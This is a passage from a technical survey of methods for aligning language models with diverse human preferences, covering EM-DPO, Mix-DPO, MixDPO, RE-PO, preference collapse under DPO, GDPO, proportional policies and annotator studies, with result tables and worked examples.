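| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
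| DPO with known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

With two phrases, EM-DPO does no better overall than ignoring the groups, as the theory predicts. With three, it helps the two opposed personalities but closes only about a quarter of the gap to DPO with known groups. Part of this gain may be unrelated to identifiability, because a choice among three also gives more information per user than a choice between two. Each accuracy also has a standard error of about 3 points if it comes from the 256 evaluation examples that the paper lists.

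### Four countries

The second test uses GlobalOpinionQA, the survey data that Ramesh and colleagues also used. Simulated users came from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions. For each question, the researchers drew the preferred answer from the survey distribution for the user's country and the rejected one at random. Since each user answered many questions, the theory does not rule out finding the groups from binary choices.

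| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| DPO with known countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.8% |

EM-DPO is more accurate than plain DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its overall gain is a negligible 0.3 points. Even when the countries are known, the gain is less than a point, so the four populations probably agree too often on these questions for separate policies to matter much.

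The paper emphasizes a different measure, the reward margin, which is the average score difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. EM-DPO has larger margins than plain DPO for all four countries, and its margins exceed even those of DPO with known countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO finds structure within the country labels. This is possible, but a margin also grows when a policy becomes more extreme without ordering more pairs correctly, and the accuracies fit that explanation better.

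The min-max regret step has clearer results. The table gives the regret of the worst-served group.

| | Countries | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the group policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |

The highest regret among the groups falls by 46% on the country data and 17% on the personality data. The equal mixture does worst because it often answers a user with a policy trained for a different group. On the personality data, the group with the second-highest regret does slightly worse under the merged policy (1.74) than under plain DPO (1.46).

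These regrets are measured for the groups that EM inferred, using the group policies' own scores as rewards. If EM inferred the groups badly, a low regret is little evidence that the policy serves real people well. This is a particular concern for the personalities, where the researchers used four groups although the data contain three.

### Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, also fit several policies by EM, but they compute responsibilities for each comparison instead of each annotator. Their model of the labels is the pooled preference formula with weights that may depend on the prompt x:

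P(a≻b) = Σ_k w_k(x)·σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b)).

The responsibility of component k for one label is w_k(x)·σ_k divided by the sum of this product over all components, where σ_k is the probability that component k gives to the observed choice. Each component then trains on the labels weighted by its responsibilities. In Mix-DPO, the weights w_k are the same for every prompt and equal the average responsibilities, as in EM-DPO. In MoE-DPO (mixture of experts), a small network predicts these weights from the prompt and is trained to match the responsibilities. The network can also take user information as input.

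This method doesn't need annotator identities, but it gets very little information from each label. In the worked example, one label raised the annotator's probability of belonging to group 2 only from 0.30 to 0.46, and Mix-DPO never combines that label with others from the same person. If the weights don't depend on the prompt, the method can't detect tastes that are exactly opposed and equally strong.

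EM-DPO assumes that the prompt carries no information about the group, while MoE-DPO is useful only if it does. MoE-DPO therefore suits differences that show in the prompt, such as the subject of a question. When two people give opposite labels to the same prompt, its network assigns both people the same weights.

Bohne and colleagues also combine the components' rewards in an unusual way, as log Σ_k w_k·exp(r_k(a)), which is close to a maximum. If two equally weighted components assign rewards of 4 and 0 to a response, the combined reward is 3.3, while the average is 2. A response can therefore score well when only one component gives it a high reward.

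The Mix-DPO experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. The model had three output layers on a shared network, and the labels came from three automatic measures of positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. Mix-DPO scored higher than DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). Fixing the weights at one third gave nearly the same scores (0.646 for sentiment, 0.239 for grammar and 0.318 for informativeness), so learning the weights contributed little.

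The average responsibilities moved only from 0.33 each to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, although the paper describes the components as clearly separated. The difference between 0.35 and 0.31 could arise if one component predicted a label with probability 0.70 and another with 0.62.

The MoE-DPO experiment combined labels on movie reviews and book reviews and used a model with two output layers. Sentiment rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for movies and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Both kinds of review used the same sentiment measure, so the experiment shows that the method can handle two subjects but doesn't test it on two groups who want different things.

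### MixDPO, a distribution of strengths

In *MixDPO*, a different method with almost the same name, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) assume that preferences vary in strength and learn the distribution of that strength, without assigning anyone to a group. The idea comes from the mixed logit, a model economists use when people differ in their sensitivity to things like price.

In ordinary DPO, β multiplies the difference Δ between the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the winner and the loser. MixDPO replaces β with a random strength ρ and minimizes

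−E[log E_ρ[σ(ρ·Δ)]].

Training adjusts the policy together with the two parameters of the distribution of ρ, which is either log-normal or gamma. The log-normal version averages over 16 random draws and takes about 2% longer than DPO. The gamma version has an exact formula, but computing it takes about 10% longer.

Both distributions allow only positive strengths, so the model treats everyone as agreeing on which response is better and differing only in how consistently they choose it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section. If 30% of people really prefer b to a, MixDPO can represent them only as people with weak preferences who happened to choose b.

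The loss also reduces the effect of labels that strongly contradict the policy. Suppose ρ is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the policy disfavours the winner of a comparison, with Δ = −2. Such a label is 48 times as likely at strength 1 as at strength 3, so the loss gives strength 1 almost all the weight. The gradient with respect to Δ then has magnitude 0.92, compared with 1.96 for ordinary DPO at the average strength of 2. This helps if the label was a mistake, but it also weakens the labels of a minority with different preferences.

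The table gives the win rates against the same model before preference training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses to 425 prompts. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets have diverse annotators, while those of HH-RLHF come from a narrower pool.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
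| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version never does worse than DPO, but its gain is statistically significant only for Pythia on PRISM. The gamma version beats DPO by 11 points in that setting but trails it by 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF, and those losses are also significant. The evaluation relies on a single automatic judge, so it can't show whether minority groups benefit from either version.

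To answer that question, Imai and colleagues compare how strongly each policy favours the response that people preferred. On PRISM, these margins rose for subgroups by age, gender, education and employment. However, part of the rise may come from the form of the loss. If 95% of labels favour one response, ordinary DPO at strength 2 raises the margin only to Δ = 1.47, while the mixture of strengths 1 and 3 raises it to about 2.2. The same labels then produce a larger margin, even though the policy is no better at following each group's preferences.

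The variance of the learned strengths shrank quickly on HH-RLHF and more slowly on the other two datasets. Imai and colleagues treat this variance as a measure of how diverse a dataset's preferences are. It's a reasonable indicator, but prompts that are hard to judge could produce the same pattern.

### Starting points, group numbers and small groups

The EM-DPO algorithm starts from K copies of the reference model with equal group shares. If nothing distinguished the copies, they would assign the same probabilities to every choice, all responsibilities would equal 1/K, and training would turn every copy into the plain DPO policy. To avoid this, Chidambaram and colleagues start from clusters of annotators formed with K-means. They warn that EM is sensitive to the starting point and may settle at a poor solution, and they suggest demographic data or another language model's judgment as alternatives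 to K-means.

The developer also chooses the number of groups, K. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several values on a validation set and chose four for both datasets, because the reward margins improved little beyond that. Accuracy showed no trend as K changed. Their validation set contained many labels from each true group, and a developer with such data would already know a lot about the groups. Memory use also grows in proportion to K, which pushes developers toward a small number.

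Choosing too few groups merges people with different preferences. In the three-group population, 40% rank a≻b≻c, 35% rank b≻c≻a and 25% rank c≻a≻b. If EM with K = 2 puts the two smaller groups together, 58% of the merged group rank b first, but everyone in it prefers c to a, so c has the highest Borda count (0.71, compared with 0.58 for b). At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the merged group's policy answers c about 98% of the time, so the majority who rank b first would almost never see it.

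Members of small groups are also hard to identify, because a group's estimated share is the prior in the responsibility formula. The three labels in the worked example together favoured group 2 by a factor of 3.9. If the group's share is 30%, two labels of that average strength make membership more likely than not, but if its share is 2%, it takes nine. When annotators give only a few labels each, members of a 2% group mostly count as members of larger groups, which lowers the group's estimated share further.

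### A different taste or a mistake

Groups found by EM may not correspond to tastes. Annotators who click at random form a group whose policy stays at the reference. All its scores are zero, so its regret is zero whatever the merged policy does, which makes the group fairly harmless in the regret step. Annotators with a consistent bad habit, such as always choosing the longer answer without reading either, are more of a problem, because EM gives them their own policy and min-max regret then protects their habit as if it were a taste.

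Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, start from the opposite assumption, that each pair has one correct label and that any deviation is an error. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that their label is correct. If the policy gives the observed choice probability p, the method estimates the probability that the label is correct as

q = p·η / (p·η + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

It then trains the policy on the soft label q and sets each annotator's reliability to the average of q over their labels. This is again EM, but the unobserved variable is whether each label is correct.

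The DPO version models the probability of a label as η·σ(m) + (1 − η)·σ(−m), where m is the winner's score minus the loser's. A mixture of two groups with rewards r and −r gives the same formula. EM-DPO would train a policy for the second group, while RE-PO treats that group's labels as errors.

Suppose an annotator from a real minority starts with a reliability of 0.8 but consistently makes choices that the policy gives a probability of 0.1. Then q is 0.31 for each label, and a full update lowers the annotator's reliability to 0.31. Once reliability is below one half, q falls below p, and each label pushes the policy away from the response the annotator chose. The minority's labels then count as extra evidence for the majority's taste, which is worse for the minority than plain pooling.

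RE-PO raised win rates by up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B as base models. It also improved results on MultiPref. These gains show that discounting unusual labels can help when the goal is a single standard of quality. Because AlpacaEval 2 uses only one judge, it doesn't measure whether the answers became worse for people with other tastes.

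Most datasets lack the information needed to tell whether disagreement is noise or a difference in taste. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous labels can split evenly because everyone chooses at random, because two fixed camps oppose each other, or because nobody has a preference and the form forces a choice. Repeated labels from the same person reveal the fixed camps, and an option to abstain reveals the forced choices.

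Saravanan and colleagues ran simulations with 512 anonymous labels per pair and up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with the option to abstain. They could reliably decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalize the answer or ask for more information only when they had both repeats and abstentions. They don't claim that all persistent disagreement should influence the model. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading will do so again on a repeat, just like someone who really prefers long answers.

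## When a single policy keeps minority answers

Developers often deploy one policy for everybody, even when they have identified groups in the data. When the groups want different answers to the same prompt, that policy can behave in three ways. It can always give the same answer, either the majority's favourite or a compromise such as a medium-length summary. It can give each group's answer in proportion to the group's share. If its input includes information about the user, it can give each group the answer that group prefers.

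Suppose 70% of users want response a and 30% want response b. The table shows how often users get the answer they want.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| a 70% of the time, b 30% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Each group's own answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes the model always knows the user's group. Without that knowledge, the proportional policy sometimes gives minority users the answer they prefer, but it satisfies fewer users than always answering a. DPO can produce either policy from the same labels, depending on β.

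### How β sets the minority's share

With only two responses, DPO fits the pooled labels exactly, so the score difference is s(a) − s(b) = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. If the reference policy is uniform, the definition of the score then gives

π(a)/π(b) = (0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

At β = 1 the policy matches the label frequencies and answers a 70% of the time. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a is about 4,800 times as likely as b, and b keeps 0.02% of the probability. At this setting, a group would need 44.5% of the labels for its answer to keep a tenth of the probability. The next table gives the probability of b for three reference policies.

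| β | Reference gives b 50% | Reference gives b 10% | Reference gives b 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 7% | 72% |
| 1 | 30% | 4.5% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.08% |

A large β keeps the policy near its reference, while a small β nearly eliminates the minority answer b regardless of the reference. Setting β = 1 gives the right proportions only if the reference gives both answers equal probability.

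Adjusting β may not help at all. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed this in an early experiment in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, using a toy model with two possible answers. People preferred one answer two thirds of the time and the other one third, but the reference model gave the less popular answer only 23% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the labels can only lower that share, because it multiplies the odds by a factor that favours the popular answer. The share stays near 23% with a strong KL penalty and falls towards zero with a weak one, so no setting reaches one third. The paper calls a model agglomerative if it puts all its probability on the majority's favourite, and inclusive if it preserves the population's distribution.

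### Preference collapse and a regularizer against it

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the near-disappearance of minority preferences. In its example, 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% the other. An accurate reward model gives the first response a slightly higher reward, so a policy that maximizes reward without a penalty always gives that response. With a KL penalty of weight β and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the less popular response would keep 40% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 2% at β = 0.01.

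The distortion arises when the policy is optimized against the reward, so a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same family doesn't remove the distortion. Stopping training early doesn't remove it either, because the objective itself is distorted.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with −log π(a), so the policy maximizes

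E_π[r(a) − log π(a)].

The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The whole expression equals the ordinary KL-regularized objective with β = 1 and a uniform reference, up to a constant, so the best policy is proportional to exp(r(a)). This is the distribution the rewards imply under the Luce choice rule.

A uniform reference is awkward for text because most strings are gibberish, and entropy rewards the policy for producing them too. The practical version of the method therefore considers only responses that resemble natural language. Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B (about 41%). A divergence of 1.57 is still large, since it means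 the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, almost five times as likely under the policy as under its target.

The target distribution can also differ from the groups' shares. Suppose 60% of people rank a≻c≻b and 40% rank b≻c≻a. Nobody ranks c first, but the Bradley-Terry fit to their pooled labels implies a distribution of 43% a, 25% b and 33% c. Preference matching would reproduce this distribution and so give c, the compromise, a third of the probability. With only two responses, the fit reproduces the label shares exactly, so the problem disappears.

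### One view with many wordings

Xu and colleagues proposed inclusive learning as their own way to preserve the population's distribution. It uses the log-probability of a response as its reward, so the loss for one label is

−log[π(a_w) / (π(a_w) + π(a_l))],

where a_w is the winner and a_l the loser. This is the SPO loss with α = 1 and equal pair weights. In the toy experiment it recovered the correct one-third share, and with enough labels it also reproduces the 70/30 split.

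A later version adds a KL penalty, and Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that it fails when one view has many more wordings than another. They assume that 60% of people want a message from one set and 40% want a message from another, and that nobody cares about the wording within a set. The majority's set contains 10 messages and the minority's contains n. For any pair with one message from each set, the loss pushes the ratio of their probabilities to 60:40, or 1.5. Ignoring the KL penalty, which matters less as the labels accumulate, the total probabilities of the two sets are then in the ratio 15:n, and the majority's view gets

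15/(15 + n).

With the same labels, this is 60% when n = 10, 13% when n = 100 and 1.5% when n = 1,000. Xu and colleagues expect the effect to favour long answers. There are far more ways to write an idea that takes a thousand words than one that takes ten, so the policy will mostly express the longer idea even if fewer people want it.

Preference matching has the same weakness, since its solution gives every wording a probability that depends only on its reward. DPO avoids this because its solution also multiplies by the reference probability. In the same example at β = 1, the ratio of the majority view's total probability to the minority view's would be 1.5 times the ratio under the reference. If the reference gave the majority's view 80% of the time, as in Xu and colleagues' simulations, the DPO policy would give it 86% of the time for any n. This dependence on the reference model is the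 bias that Xiao and colleagues set out to remove.

Equivalent responses cause a different error when annotators choose among three or more options. If people are equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat" as a favourite pet, the Luce rule predicts that they will choose "dog" only a third of the time once "feline" is added to the list, although real dog lovers would not change their minds. This happens because the rule assumes that the ratio between two options' choice probabilities never depends on the other options, which is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

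Fitting choices among several responses with the Luce rule can reverse a majority. If 60% of annotators prefer one view, and each annotator sees two wordings of that view and one of the other, the majority may split evenly between its two wordings. The three messages then win 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices, so the fit gives the minority's message the highest reward. Xu and colleagues reproduced the problem with answers about whether J. Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated annotators chose an answer by GPT-4 over one by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of test choices correctly, but one trained on sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer predicted fewer than 50%. Choices among three responses can help identify hidden groups, but only if the developer controls for near-duplicates.

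### Weighting down near-duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use pair weights to stop duplicates from affecting the reward model. They represent each response as a feature vector, such as one that a language model computes from its text. The weight w(a) of a response a is the fraction of the feature space that lies closer to a than to any other response in the data. They multiply the loss on each pair (a,b) by w(a)·w(b).

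In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three responses sit at corners of a unit square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response, at a distance of 0.1, changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the copy gets 0.395. The third response and its copy together weigh 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375. They prove that, with these weights, adding a copy changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is similar enough and people's rewards vary smoothly across the space. Standard Bradley-Terry training lacks this property.

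The weights would correct the paraphrase problem in the three-group population, where adding a paraphrase of response a halves the relative weight of (b,c) and moves b from first place to joint last. If a and its paraphrase share a weight of one third, all pairs of contents have equal total weight again, and b returns to first place.

To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic that the standard reward model scored highest from romance to art, but barely changed the weighted model's rewards. They built the dataset to show the problem, and say it doesn't establish how common duplicates are in practice.

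Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the chosen features and distance measure. Two long answers that reach opposite conclusions may differ by a single "not", and with poorly chosen features they could count as copies.

Stable rewards also don't restore the proportions in inclusive learning, where the reward of each wording is already correct and the error comes from adding up the probabilities of many wordings. A developer could use the weights a second time, as the reference policy, so that π(a) is proportional to w(a)·exp(r(a)). If the two views occupied equal parts of the space, their shares would then be 60% and 40% for any number of wordings. But a view that occupied more of the space would still get too much probability.

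### Choosing a view before the words

Another solution is to have the model choose a view first and then write an answer that expresses it. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, call their version group distributional preference optimization (GDPO). Each response begins with a belief token, a special symbol that stands for a position such as "very bad". The probability of a text y is then

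π(y) = Σ_b π(b)·π(y | b),

where b runs over the beliefs. Since the model gives each belief a probability directly, the number of ways to phrase it no longer matters.

The loss has a calibration part and a DPO part. The calibration part pulls the probabilities of the belief tokens towards a target distribution, which the developer can estimate by counting the beliefs in the data or set by hand. The DPO part is the usual DPO loss conditioned on the belief token. A label from someone who opposes a policy therefore trains only the answers that follow the "oppose" token, so it doesn't cancel a label from a supporter.

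Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from GlobalOpinionQA questions, using the answer distributions of the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They also trained the models to write movie reviews, with the star rating as the belief. The gap between the model's belief distribution and the target widened during DPO training and narrowed during GDPO training. The comparison favours GDPO because its loss contains the target distribution, while DPO has to learn the proportions from pairs whose rejected answers express randomly chosen beliefs.

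They also report that DPO's score margins for minority labels were negative and kept falling. If a minority label and a majority label concern the same two responses, one margin is the negative of the other, so even a perfectly proportional policy has a negative margin for the minority. With a 70/30 split, that margin should settle at −0.85. The continuing fall and the growing distance from the target are better evidence of a problem than the negative sign.

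GDPO requires a list of beliefs and a belief label for each response. This is feasible for survey questions and star ratings, but harder for a request such as "plan my weekend", where nobody knows the relevant positions in advance. When a list exists, the model can also answer according to the user's group, because the developer or the user can set the belief token instead of sampling it.

### What pairwise labels reveal about shares

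Anonymous pairwise labels alone are often not enough to recover exact proportions. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank a≻c≻b and 40% rank b≻c≻a. A second population, in which 40% rank a≻b≻c, 20% rank a≻c≻b and 40% rank c≻b≻a, produces identical labels on every pair. In both, a beats b, a beats c and c beats b, each in 60% of labels. But b is the first choice of 40% of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

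Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore look for a policy that is as close to proportional as the labels allow. They start from a simple limit. Anyone who ranks a first also prefers a to every other response, so the share of people who rank a first cannot exceed the lowest percentage that a wins against any opponent. Call this limit u(a). Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to its limit:

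π(a) = u(a) / Σ_b u(b).

For the two populations with identical labels, the limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the policy is 43% a, 29% b and 29% c. Each response's probability is at least 71% of its first-choice share in either population, and no other policy can guarantee a higher percentage for both. In the three-group population, the limits are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to one, so they must equal the true shares and the policy is exactly proportional. The maximal lottery for the same population is 50/20/30, because it depends on the majority margins instead of the group shares.

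Kim and colleagues state what they want from such a policy as four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction may depend on the population.
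- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can raise the probability of its favourite only to a limit that depends on the group's size and stays below 100%.

The rule satisfies all four axioms. Borda counting and maximal lotteries both violate the two axioms about population shares, since either can assign zero probability to a group's favourite response. The rule guarantees an α of at least 1/Σ_b u(b), which a developer can compute from the labels, and α is never more than one. With M responses, no method that uses only pairwise labels can guarantee α above 2/M for every population, so the worst-case guarantee weakens as M grows.

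By lying about its preferences, a group with share w can raise the probability of its favourite answer to at most (1 + w)/2. For a 25% group this is 62.5%, which is a weak guarantee. A tighter bound, u/(u + 1 − w), uses the limit u for the group's favourite. For the 25% group in the three-group population, this bound is 25%, which its favourite already has, so lying can't raise that probability.

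The rule conflicts with majority voting. If a response beats every other by majority, a Condorcet-consistent method must always choose it, so every other group's favourite gets zero probability. Kim and colleagues propose a compromise in which π(a) is proportional to u(a)·exp(τ·u(a)). (They write β for τ. This report uses τ because a large τ concentrates the policy, whereas a large KL strength β spreads it.) In the three-group population, τ = 0 gives 40/35/25 and τ = 10 gives 60/32/8. In the limit of infinite τ, the policy always answers a.

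In rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people, plain RLHF's choice beat a random movie 78% of the time, but plain RLHF gave no probability to some movies that people ranked first. The proportional rule won only 60% of these comparisons, with an α of 0.49. The limits u averaged 0.19, while the first-choice shares of 20 movies must average 0.05, so the labels left a lot of uncertainty about the shares.

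Results on language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The proportional version reached an α of only 0.09, so at least one colour got less than a tenth of its proportional share. DPO's α was zero, but its answers beat the original model's 86% of the time, compared with 62% for the proportional version. On more realistic prompts, α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when the simulated groups differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise.

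The theory also assumes that everyone labels according to a fixed ranking. If people in the three-group population make Bradley-Terry mistakes with a reward step of 1, the limits become about 0.51, 0.48 and 0.42, and the policy changes from 40/35/25 to 36/34/30. Label noise therefore moves the policy towards uniform, which helps small groups whether or not their share justifies it.

### A small set of reward functions

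Halpern et al. represent disagreement with several reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking. The functions r_1, …, r_k have weights α_1, …, α_k that sum to one. The set's prediction for a pair (a, b) is the total weight of the functions that score a above b. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this prediction and the true fraction of annotators who prefer a, averaged over prompts and pairs of base-model responses, is at most ε.

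A set with one reward function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated but far too large to use. A much smaller set is enough. If we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the fraction of the population that prefers a. This is at most 1/(4k). The same bound holds for the average over all pairs, so at least one set of k functions has a mean squared error no larger than 1/(4k). For 25 functions, that is 0.01, or a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points, however many annotators or responses there are.

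This argument proves that a good set exists but doesn't show how to find it, since nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Halpern et al. show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known preference fractions, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist. They instead build an approximate set in stages. Each stage trains a new reward model on the calibration error the current set leaves, adds the model to the mixture and adjusts the weights. The method needs no annotator identities and treats disagreement as a soft label. If n people label each pair, chance adds p(1 − p)/n to the measured error, but this amount is the same for every set, so a developer can still compare sets.

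In the experiments, the sets of reward functions had a lower calibration error than the best possible single function, and the functions within each set differed from one another. The single-function benchmark is fairly easy to beat because one function must predict that everyone prefers the same response. On a pair with a 70/30 split, its squared error is at least 0.09, while two functions that rank the responses in opposite orders, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, have no error.

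Calibration also doesn't determine whose answers are kept. The two populations have identical labels, so a set that copies either one is perfectly calibrated. Sampling from one set would give b 40% of the time and never c, while the other would give c 40% of the time and never b. Halpern et al. acknowledge that the true distribution of preferences can't be recovered and accept any calibrated set.

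They train one policy per reward function and describe three ways to use the policies, which match the three kinds of behaviour at the start of this section. The system can query every policy and either show the range of answers or combine them into one statement. It can choose the policy that suits a user's stated preference. It can also sample a policy according to the weights, which makes the system behave like a single proportional policy.

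### Unreliable answers

The clearest drawback of a proportional policy is that no user can rely on it, because the same question may get contradictory answers on different days. Randomizing also cannot raise the average reward above that of the best single answer, because the average reward of a mixture is a weighted average of the rewards of its answers.

Users can ask again if the first answer doesn't suit them. Someone in the 30% minority who requests five answers has an 83% chance of seeing b at least once, compared with 0.1% under the collapsed policy at β = 0.1. A system could also show both answers at once where the format allows it. Random sampling suits uses where variety is valuable, such as story writing and recommendations, and Halpern et al. recommend it mainly for those. For repeated advice, a developer could draw a policy once for each user and keep it, which would make the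 answers consistent but no more likely to suit that user.

Proportions also matter when someone uses a model to learn what people want. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90/10 split and a 20/80 split call for different decisions. But the chain would have to sample a proportional policy many times to see the split, so a single answer that states it would be more useful.

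Answering by group is more reliable if the user's group is known, but Halpern et al. warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. They keep their sets of reward functions small partly for this reason.

### Mistakes and harmful views

Some minority answers are mistakes, and a policy shouldn't keep them. If 5% of labels favour a wrong drug dose, a proportional policy recommends it in one answer out of 20. At β = 0.1 with an even reference, a policy trained on the same labels would almost never recommend it. This sharpening also removes minority tastes, and a developer can't tell from anonymous labels whether a 5% share represents a taste or a mistake. Even when everyone has the same taste, a policy at β = 1 reproduces their labelling errors.

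A developer could reasonably limit proportional answers to questions where people legitimately differ. Halpern et al. say that a shared standard may hold for goals such as safety. The developer then has to decide which questions are matters of taste, but many prompts, such as a request for a diet plan, mix taste with fact.

Halpern et al. also propose removing outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with the population much more often than the best single function does. They prove that removal reduces calibration only slightly if the original set was accurate enough, but the guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose the original set has a typical error of one percentage point and the best single function disagrees with annotators 10% of the time. One version of the theorem then covers removing functions that disagree more than 56% of the time, but guarantees only that the typical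 error afterwards is at most 26 points. Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm, since it treats a harmless but rare taste as an outlier but not a widespread false belief.

GDPO lets the developer set the target shares by hand, so a harmful or false position can get a target of zero while the other positions keep their relative proportions. Choosing which positions to exclude is no easier, but the targets form a list that other people can read and dispute. A small β, by contrast, removes unpopular answers without anyone choosing which ones.

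## What measurements with human annotators show

Most tests of these methods, including those of the average-reward losses, use simulated preferences. Fewer studies use human annotators, but they have found two problems that simulations usually leave out. Members of the same demographic group often disagree with one another, and the responses that annotators judge are often too similar to show where their preferences differ.

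### Who rated what

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025; AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated each of five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. The answers came from a language model without safety filtering, so some were offensive.

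Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85% of cases. This figure overstates the conflict because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as a disagreement. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement, is more informative. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each demographic group, and 0.38 among both women and men. Noise could explain some of this disagreement, but Halpern et al. note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A demographic tag therefore doesn't identify people who share a reward function, although group-weighting methods assume it does.

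Groups also differed. The table lists the differences that were significant in a regression controlling for age, country and the other traits.

| Group | Compared with | Rating | Change in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
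| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

Ali and colleagues report group differences as changes in odds, so their statement that men rated responses "18% less toxic" describes a smaller difference than it seems to. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would. If 40% of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 49% of Black participants would. The differences are probably real, because the regression tested 70 effects and chance alone would be expected to make fewer than one of them significant at the 1% level. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

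### Models tuned on one group's ratings

The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and of men, of liberals and of conservatives, and of White and of Black participants, with the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. These effects are small but consistent across the seven models. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by race had at most 690 ratings on each side.

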